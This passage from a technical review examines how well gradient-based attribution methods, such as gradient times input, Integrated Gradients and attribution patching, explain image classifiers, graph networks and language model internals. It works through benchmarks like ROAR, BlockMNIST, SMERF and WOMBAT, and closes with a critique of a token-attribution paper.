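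Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the patch test with more methods. The raw gradient beat only the random order, and gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did slightly better. PatternAttribution was well ahead of all three, but Guided Backprop and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did about as well as PatternAttribution. Neither of these two methods learns anything about distractors, so a good result in this test is weak evidence that a method has removed them.

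They also showed that PatternAttribution fails when the output is saturated, although it passes the constant-shift test. They trained a network to compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$ from the measurements $(z + \epsilon, \epsilon)$. For $z$ above 1 the ReLU is inactive, so PatternAttribution gives both features zero. Integrated Gradients credits the first feature but also the second, which contains only $\epsilon$. Their combined method, which averages PatternAttribution's modified gradients along a path and multiplies the average by the distance from the baseline, came first in the patch test.

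The combination removes only part of the distractor. In Schwarzenberg and Castle's formula for the linear case, each score is the Integrated Gradients score times the pattern, which gives $(y + \epsilon, 0)$ in the two-microphone example. The second feature correctly gets zero, but the first feature's score still includes the hum.

### Faithful to the model, misleading about the data

Whether the gradient is wrong here depends on what the reader wants to know. The model does use the second microphone, since the output falls by 1 when that microphone's reading rises by 1. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the microphone breaks needs this number. Kindermans and colleagues accept this in their 2016 paper. They call gradient times input "a valid decomposition of the actual function" that a ReLU network computes, provided the biases count as inputs, and object only that the decomposition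 assumes data without distractors. The 2017 paper is more critical, stating that such methods "do not produce the theoretically correct explanation for a linear model". The mathematics is the same in both papers, but the 2017 paper assumes that an explanation should show the signal.

Suppose the first microphone reads 0 and the second reads 1, so the output is −1. Compared with an input of (0, 0), only the second reading has changed. Gradient times input assigns the whole output to that reading, with scores of (0, −1). PatternAttribution gives (−1, 0), assigning the whole output to the first reading, which hasn't changed. This violates Sensitivity(a), but the scores still make sense as a description of the room. If there is hum and the first microphone reads 0, the voice must be cancelling the hum there, so $y = -1$.

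PatternAttribution's scores also depend on the data used to estimate the patterns. If someone moves the second microphone so that it also picks up half the voice, the unchanged model outputs $0.5\,y$. Patterns estimated from the new recordings give the features scores of 2 and −1 times the output, instead of 1 and 0. The same model can therefore get different maps for the same readings.

The second feature still helps predict $y$. If $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the hum has a variance of 1, the first microphone alone can account for only 25% of the variance in $y$, while the two together account for all of it. But a feature can have a high gradient score without being associated with the target. A neuroscientist who overlooks this may report that a brain region responds to a task when the model uses that region only to subtract background activity.

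Checking each high-scoring feature's correlation with the target would flag the second microphone, whose correlation is zero, but it would also wrongly flag features that are informative only in combination. For example, if $y = x_1 x_2$ and both features are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is correlated with $y$, although together they determine it.

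## Tests of the maps against removal and known answers

Small examples can show how a gradient score goes wrong, but not how large its errors are on real networks. Those errors are hard to measure because nobody knows which pixels a trained network relies on. Some researchers remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the accuracy falls. Others build a task or a network for which they know in advance which pixels matter.

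### Removing pixels and retraining

The 2016 comparison of gradients with Integrated Gradients was a removal test. Its weakness is that a photograph with thousands of pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it no matter which pixels were removed.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, but a new network trained on altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

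Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains every time. It has four steps:

- Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
- Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
- Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
- Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

A good ranking removes the useful pixels first, so *lower* accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). As controls they included a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network at all. These are the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed:

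| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Raw gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |

The raw gradient did worse than chance on all three data sets, by 18 percentage points on Birdsnap. Integrated Gradients did even worse. Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input.

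However, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the *signed* gradient, so a pixel with a large negative derivative came last. Removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative derivatives, and these may matter a lot. The paper's other results support this reading. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 57.51% when they kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest signed gradients, 56.08% when they kept the lowest 10%, and about 38% when they kept a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking also beat random pixels on ImageNet and Food 101. When they squared the gradients first, which ranks pixels by the gradient's size alone, the ranking slightly beat a random one. So the result is strong evidence against ranking pixels by signed gradients, but much weaker evidence against the usual map of absolute values.

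SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than anything else in the table. Hooker and colleagues noted that it tends to remove whole objects, whereas the single-gradient methods remove scattered pixels. This may explain part of its advantage, since a new network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR results on CIFAR-10, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry the maps are. This bias can't explain why the signed gradient did worse than the random ranking, because the random ranking also removes scattered pixels.

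Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carry information about the label. All 16 share a random disturbance. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Removing these features soon reduced accuracy without retraining, but with retraining accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that ROAR detects a bad ranking.

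But the original model uses those 12 features to help cancel the disturbance, as the second microphone did with the hum. A retrained model can cancel it using the four features that remain, so ROAR counts the other 12 as worthless. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when pixels are removed, which can differ from how much the original network depended on them.

### Sensitivity-n

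Removal also raises the question of how many features to remove at once. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares. Their measure, Sensitivity-n, makes this number explicit. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in output when all of them become zero:

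$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0})$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, sensitivity-$n$ is the same as completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion-1 satisfies it by definition when $n = 1$. No method satisfies it for every $n$ on a nonlinear network, so Ancona and colleagues measure the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output when the features are set to zero, using random sets of features of each size.

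The one-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1) shows how the best method can depend on $n$:

| Features set to zero | Fall in output | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Gradient times input gives the exact change in output when one feature is removed but not when both are, while Integrated Gradients is exact only for the pair. The same happens with the smoke alarm $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1). On a linear model, both methods are exact for any number $n$ of removed features. On a ReLU network without biases, their scores are identical, so they do equally well for every $n$.

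Some more complex methods failed in cases that gradient times input can handle. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation failed on networks with sigmoids, and DeepLIFT failed on recurrent networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of the comparison because it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so their sensitivity-n results don't cover the ordinary gradient map. Sensitivity-n also has the same flaw as the older removal tests, since it removes features without retraining the network.

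### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the absolute gradient directly. They kept only the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest gradients and trained a new network on the result. Then they did the same with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

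A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

For perceptrons trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the score was positive at every $k$ below 100%, so the raw gradient passed. On Fashion MNIST, the gradient did no better than a random ranking. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative at every $k$ below 40%.

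Shah and colleagues write that such networks "grossly violate" the assumption that large gradients mark relevant pixels, but their results for other architectures are milder. With 20% of the pixels kept, the scores were about −5 points for DenseNet-121, +2 for Inception-v3 and +1 for VGG-11. These results are poor for a method meant to find the important pixels, but only the first is clearly worse than random. They also partly conflict with the small advantage that Hooker and colleagues found for squared gradients. The two studies used different classes and removed pixels in different ways, and either difference could have affected the results.

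Shah and colleagues also ranked pixels by the gradient multiplied by the *sign* of the input, which is closer to gradient times input but ignores the input's magnitude. On CIFAR-10 this did better than the absolute gradient when they kept less than half the pixels, but on Fashion MNIST it was still no better than random.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause the most error, greatly improved the scores. Gradients from these networks had positive scores on all four data sets, and larger alterations during training raised the scores further. For the three other architectures at $k = 20\%$, the score rose to about 15 points. The raw gradient can therefore be a good guide to useful pixels, but this depends on the network, and adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images.

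### A planted block

Because retraining can't show what the original network used, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a data set in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image and carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

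Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this task, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this failure to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the pattern. The raw gradient can therefore find the right region when the useful features stay in one place.

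They also analysed a simpler data set mathematically. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are zero. The sum of the first five numbers solves this task perfectly:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five positions, wherever the signal is, and 0 for the last five. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that there is a solution with the largest possible margin whose gradients behave the same way, though the theorem does not rule out other solutions with better gradients. Networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, also gave all five positions equal weight.

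Gradient times input would give the correct answer in this case. If the signal is in the third position, the other nine inputs are zero, so only the third gets a nonzero score. Multiplying by the input wouldn't fully solve the problem in BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block also contains lines.

As with distractors, whether the leak is an error depends on the question the map is meant to answer. Drawing a digit in the uninformative block could well change the prediction, so a nonzero gradient there correctly measures the network's sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour looks natural in hindsight, but point out that someone reading the map would think the network was responding to the square pattern.

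### Networks that combine several regions

In BlockMNIST the network needs only one region of the image. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test what happens when a network has to combine several. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random places on a black background: a letter (A or B), a 10-by-10 box and a 4-by-4 box. Any of the three can be missing, so there are 12 combinations.

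Kim and colleagues choose a rule, label the images accordingly and train a convolutional network. They check its predictions on new images with every combination of objects. Since these images differ only in which objects they contain, near-perfect accuracy on all of them is good evidence that the network follows the rule. Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five are complex. In one, the answer is 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise.

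The test covered ten methods, including the raw gradient but not gradient times input. The score was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. A score above 0.5 counted as correct.

Under the simple rules, most methods did reasonably well on average, but every method failed on some images. Adding irrelevant objects made the maps worse even when the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, no method reached 0.5 on average. The maps often highlighted objects that the rule ignored, and maps for different rules looked alike, so a user couldn't tell from them which rule the network followed. Adversarial training, which had helped a lot in the tests by Shah and colleagues, did not solve the problem for complex rules, and natural backgrounds made the worst cases worse.

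The threshold is less lenient for some maps than Kim and colleagues suggest. A map that highlights exactly the outline of the large box covers 36 of the box's 100 pixels, so it can score at most 0.36, although anyone looking at it would identify the right object. But a map that highlights the wrong object fails under any threshold.

### Hand-built networks for molecules

All the networks so far learned their rules from data, so researchers had to infer those rules. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this uncertainty by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms that pass messages along their bonds. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. They tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

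The correct map highlights the atoms that belong to the motif. Matuszek and colleagues measure a map by its AUROC, the chance that a random atom from the motif scores higher than a random atom outside it, with ties counted as half. A perfect map has an AUROC of 1, and a blank map has an AUROC of 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

Each network comes in two versions, which differ only in how they combine the atoms' values into one output. Let $a_i$ be a number that is positive only if atom $i$ completes the motif. The first version takes the largest of these numbers. The second computes

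$$r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_i)\Big)$$

Both versions classify every tested molecule correctly, but their gradient maps could hardly differ more:

| Method | Average AUROC, largest value | Average AUROC, $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

In the first version, both gradient scores do as well as Integrated Gradients, and all three are perfect for one of the longest motifs. They fail mainly because taking the largest value passes the gradient to only one atom. If a molecule contains the motif twice, only one copy gets scores. Half of the motif's atoms then rank above all atoms outside the motif and half tie with them, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

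The second version produces blank maps because of saturation. With a single atom, $r_2$ simplifies to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, the one-input network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate the problem. (The function has a corner at $a = 1$, where software usually sets the derivative to zero.) Integrated Gradients recovers the motif, just as it recovered the single feature in their example.

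Integrated Gradients makes errors too. For one motif, about 15% of its maps ranked at least one atom outside the motif too high. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms without changing which molecules it detects. On that network, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for only 7.6% of the molecules, although its average AUROC was still 0.97.

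On molecules without the motif, an explainer should give scores that are all about the same, and both gradient methods always passed this check. Passing is weak evidence in their favor under $r_2$, because a method that returns only blank maps would pass too.

Matuszek and colleagues warn strongly against using WOMBAT as a ranking. WOMBAT proves that two networks can make the same decisions even when one has excellent gradient maps and the other has useless ones, but a trained network may rarely contain anything like $r_2$. The benchmark also leaves out motifs with rings, which are common in drugs.

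### What the impossibility theorem covers

Benchmarks reveal failures in particular networks, while *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines what a score can guarantee for any network. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

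A case with one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose $x$ is the savings of a loan applicant, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Two lenders use the models

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so a complete method must give savings a score of 1 in both. But if the applicant saves a little more, the first lender's output rises and the second's falls, and the applicant can't tell from the score which will happen.

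Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough to include such alternatives, these scores don't guarantee that a user does better than random guessing at two tasks. These are finding a change that would improve the outcome (algorithmic recourse) and finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They also show that the methods give wrong answers with significant probability for some very simple models, where the richness condition fails.

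The raw gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the loan example the gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a small change but not a large one.

Gradient times input isn't complete on ordinary networks with biases, so the theorem doesn't cover it there either. At $x = 1$ it gives the same 1 and −1 as the gradient. With a zero baseline, it is complete on linear models and bias-free ReLU networks, but these classes are probably not rich enough for the main theorem. The output of a bias-free ReLU network changes in proportion to the input along any line from zero, so such a network can't represent $g$. In a linear model, dividing the score by a nonzero input gives the slope exactly.

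The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, but people often state it more broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem proves that the scores alone can't guarantee that users of complete and linear methods do better than guessing, not that these users actually do no better. Someone who also knows that the model is, say, nearly linear may learn a lot from the scores.

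*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as covering highly nonlinear models, which overlooks their result for simple ones. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features. This would suit a network that outputs 1 only when two boxes are both present, because neither box alone determines the output.

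## Gradient times activation inside language models

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to every activation between the input and the output. Gradient times input can therefore score these activations as well as pixels or words, and researchers use it to find which components of a language model produce a particular behaviour. Internal scores have advantages over an ordinary saliency map because the baseline is usually explicit and anyone can check a score by changing the activation and running the rest of the model.

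Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token's position. Each layer reads these vectors, known as the residual stream, and adds its results to them. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It then takes the dot products of a position's query with the available keys, applies a softmax to get the attention weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

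### Attribution patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, consider a model that names Spain as the country Barcelona is in. To find the components responsible, they run the model on the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. They then copy one activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. This procedure is called activation patching. It measures the effect directly but requires a separate forward pass for each component. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

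Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. Let $a$ be an activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its value on the other prompt, and $L$ the loss on the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top\,\nabla_a L(a)$$

Two forward passes give every $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If $a'$ is zero, the right-hand side is the negative of gradient times input, because it estimates the effect of removing the activation. A variant called edge attribution patching scores the connections between components by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at another's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call this "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

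Stating the baseline removes the constant-shift problem, but a component with the same activation on both prompts still scores zero. An attention query, for example, can be the same on both prompts if they differ only in the words the head attends to. Kramár and colleagues score each head's output separately, partly for this reason.

Some papers don't state the baseline. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses attributions to choose which connections to edit when correcting a model's knowledge, describes the basic edge score as the activation times its gradient. This implicitly compares the activation with zero, which can lie outside the component's normal range. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that setting activations to zero can break a model even where the component is unimportant.

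Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching mainly as a filter. They rank all the components by estimated effect, then run activation patching on the top ones, which reveals any overestimates. They focus on errors where a component's estimate is wrongly near zero, because the second step never checks those components.

### Saturated attention

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and its weight on the first is the sigmoid of $s$, the difference between their query–key scores. On the original prompt $s = 6$, and patching in the other prompt's key lowers it to −2. For simplicity, let the model's output equal the attention weight. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at $s = 6$ is 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$ and misses about 98% of the effect.

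In the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the starting slope is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, close to the true 0.878. But this direction isn't always more accurate. On a task that involved completing a sentence with the right name, Kramár and colleagues got notably worse results when they patched original activations into the other prompt, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

Their ranking plots for a model with 12 billion parameters suggest that saturation is common in practice. Many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys that changed an attention weight substantially when patched. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. With $A$ and $A'$ for the weights before and after the patch, the estimate becomes

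$$(A' - A)^\top\,\nabla_A L$$

This is exact in the example because the output is linear in the weight. Changing one key leaves the proportions among the other positions' weights unchanged, so one number per query and key determines all the new weights. This avoids recomputing the softmax separately for every key, which would be slow. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

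### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the linear approximation gives −9.99 for the indirect effect, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The total is 10.1, and dividing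 by 11 gives 0.92. The result is so close to 1 partly by luck, but the component no longer looks negligible.

Of three neurons whose estimates GradDrop had corrected most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been among indirect paths.

They tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used for checking. Even uncorrected attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components one at a time, in blocks or in random subsets. Attribution patching with both corrections, which they call AtP\*, missed fewer important components. They also summarise each method's compute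 in a single average, on which GradDrop looks worse because it needs extra backward passes at the outset. On the Barcelona prompt, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement in attention components, while GradDrop recovered the worst-missed neurons. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

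These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues did not test how close the estimated effects were in size to the true ones. But they do offer a check that saliency maps usually lack, which is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compute a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

Activation patching is also an imperfect standard. Later components sometimes compensate when an earlier one changes, so patching a component that normally produces the behavior can have little effect. The same problem occurs in the smoke alarm with two sensors, either of which is sufficient to trigger it. Even a perfect approximation to activation patching would have this problem.

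### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging gradients, as Integrated Gradients does. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, compute the gradient at each blend, and use the average in place of the single gradient. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

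where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the prompts' embeddings. They found five steps sufficient. If $s$ in the attention example moves in a straight line from −2 to 6, five steps give an estimate of −0.78, or 89% of the true change, compared with 2% for the single gradient. In a real model, blending the embeddings doesn't move internal activations in straight lines, so this average lacks the completeness guarantee of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

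One test of averaged gradients used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between components, and six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, the researchers selected a small set of connections, called a circuit, and replaced the activations on all the others with values from a contrasting prompt. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before after this replacement. Circuits chosen with averaged gradients were more faithful than those chosen with a single gradient on many of the tasks, and at least as faithful on the rest. Circuits chosen by real activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

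Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the patch. The single gradient fails completely for this measure. On the unpatched prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every connection scores zero. Averaging the gradient over blended prompts avoids this, because the gradient is nonzero away from the minimum.

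*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses the averaged version for its knowledge edits because the single gradient can miss important intermediate components. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in computer vision. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, they score the hidden units of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They consider activation times gradient at a single point prone to noise, and they use Integrated Gradients with ten steps for their main results. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, then finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. They also found that contributions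 were concentrated in fewer places than activations whichever scoring method they used, so that finding does not depend on averaging.

### Why layer normalisation breaks the sum

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient-times-input scores add up to the output because the output grows in proportion to the input. Layer normalisation removes that proportionality. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean, it computes

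$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

up to a constant factor. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $k$ does not change $N(x)$, so any output $f$ that depends on $x$ only through $N$ satisfies $f(kx) = f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The scores add up to zero whatever the prediction is. For example, if the output is the first entry of $N(x)$, it equals 0.6 at $x = (3, 4)$. Its gradient there is (0.128, −0.096), so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384.

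In practice, programs add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the average square $v$ before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero. A fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + v)$ of the scores' sum then remains after the normalisation, which is about 0.00001 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $v = 1$. The residual stream after the last layer usually reaches the output only through a final normalisation, so its scores add up to almost zero. Earlier in the model, each layer adds its results to a stream that has not been normalised, so the sum need not be zero, but there is no reason to expect it to match the output either.

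Ameen Ali and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, dividing by a fixed 5 gives the gradient (0.2, 0) and scores of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. Ali and colleagues also treated attention weights as constants, because a head multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input.

Freezing the divisor also changes the estimates of attribution patching, and not always for the better:

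| Vector that replaces (3, 4) | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| (3.6, 4.8) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The frozen version is exact when the two vectors have the same length, and it captures the large effect in the second row that the ordinary gradient misses. In the last row only the length changes, which doesn't affect the output of layer normalisation, but the frozen version gives a nonzero effect. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same simplified model and found that freezing helps when the vectors have equal lengths or point in very different directions, and mostly hurts when they are close together. They therefore expected it to help with patches to the whole residual stream, but not with patches to the small components they studied.

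### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested frozen quantities on real models. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the factor $a' - a$ but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It changes the backward pass in four places:

| Part of the model | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Hold the divisor constant |
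| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Smooth activation function, $x\,\Phi(x)$ | Hold $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| Product of two activations | Give each factor half the credit |

The last change corrects the double counting that gradient times input produces for $x_1 x_2$. Like attribution patching, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

One experiment compared attribution patching and relevance patching with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The task was to predict who receives an object in a sentence about two people, and the second prompt of each pair swapped the names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching also did better on the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The gains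 were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues got good results where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006, but the two groups scored different components. Kramár and colleagues scored individual neurons and the parts of attention heads, and warned that the approximation might be worse for larger components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched entire MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors, where the change is larger and layer normalisation matters more. Their comparison changes several rules at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from freezing the divisor.

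A method that freezes the attention weights misses effects that work by changing those weights. In the saturated-head example, the whole effect passes through a key, but such a method gives that key a score of exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not queries or keys. Their method could therefore do well in these tests and still miss a component that works by redirecting a later head's attention.

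Relevance patching was also used to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters. The circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, and finding them required computing fewer gradients.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic also used frozen quantities in the attribution graphs it published in 2025, but to build a substitute model for which gradient times activation is exact, rather than to approximate the original model. Its researchers replaced the MLPs with a trained network whose units, called features, are mostly inactive and often easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

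In this substitute, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms. Suppose one feature receives $2a_1 - 0.5a_2 + e$, where $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 2$ are earlier features and the error term $e$ is 0.4. The contributions are 6, −1 and 0.4, which add up to the feature's input, 5.4. Each contribution is an activation times a derivative, and because the function is linear, there is no saturation between one feature and the next. These contributions are the connections in the graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

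The graph is exact only for the substitute model with its frozen values. Because the attention weights are held constant, the graph can show what information a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. If a feature works only by changing a later head's attention, the graph doesn't connect it to that effect. The graph also includes error terms as contributors but doesn't explain them. It omits inactive features because their value is zero, even if a feature's absence allowed the prediction. Researchers therefore need to change features in the original model to check that a graph describes it correctly.

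### Attribution to input tokens

Users of language models often want to know which words in a prompt led to a particular word in the answer. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first-order gradients are inadequate for this because they vanish where the output is flat. Their score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ measures how much attention carries the token's information to the predicted position. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the log-probability, using second derivatives, and $I_i$ is the change in the output distribution when a mask replaces the token. They set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

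Pramanik and colleagues also claim that Integrated Gradients fails in flat regions. Their example is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

with the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). The unit is inactive along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. They call this a failure because the input (2.1, 0) would produce an output of 0.1.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, which is zero here because the output is zero at both the baseline and the input. To explain the output at (2.1, 0), that point has to be the input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients then correctly gives the first feature 0.1. Integrated Gradients can give zero to a feature that matters, as it does for the larger input of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but this example doesn't show that.

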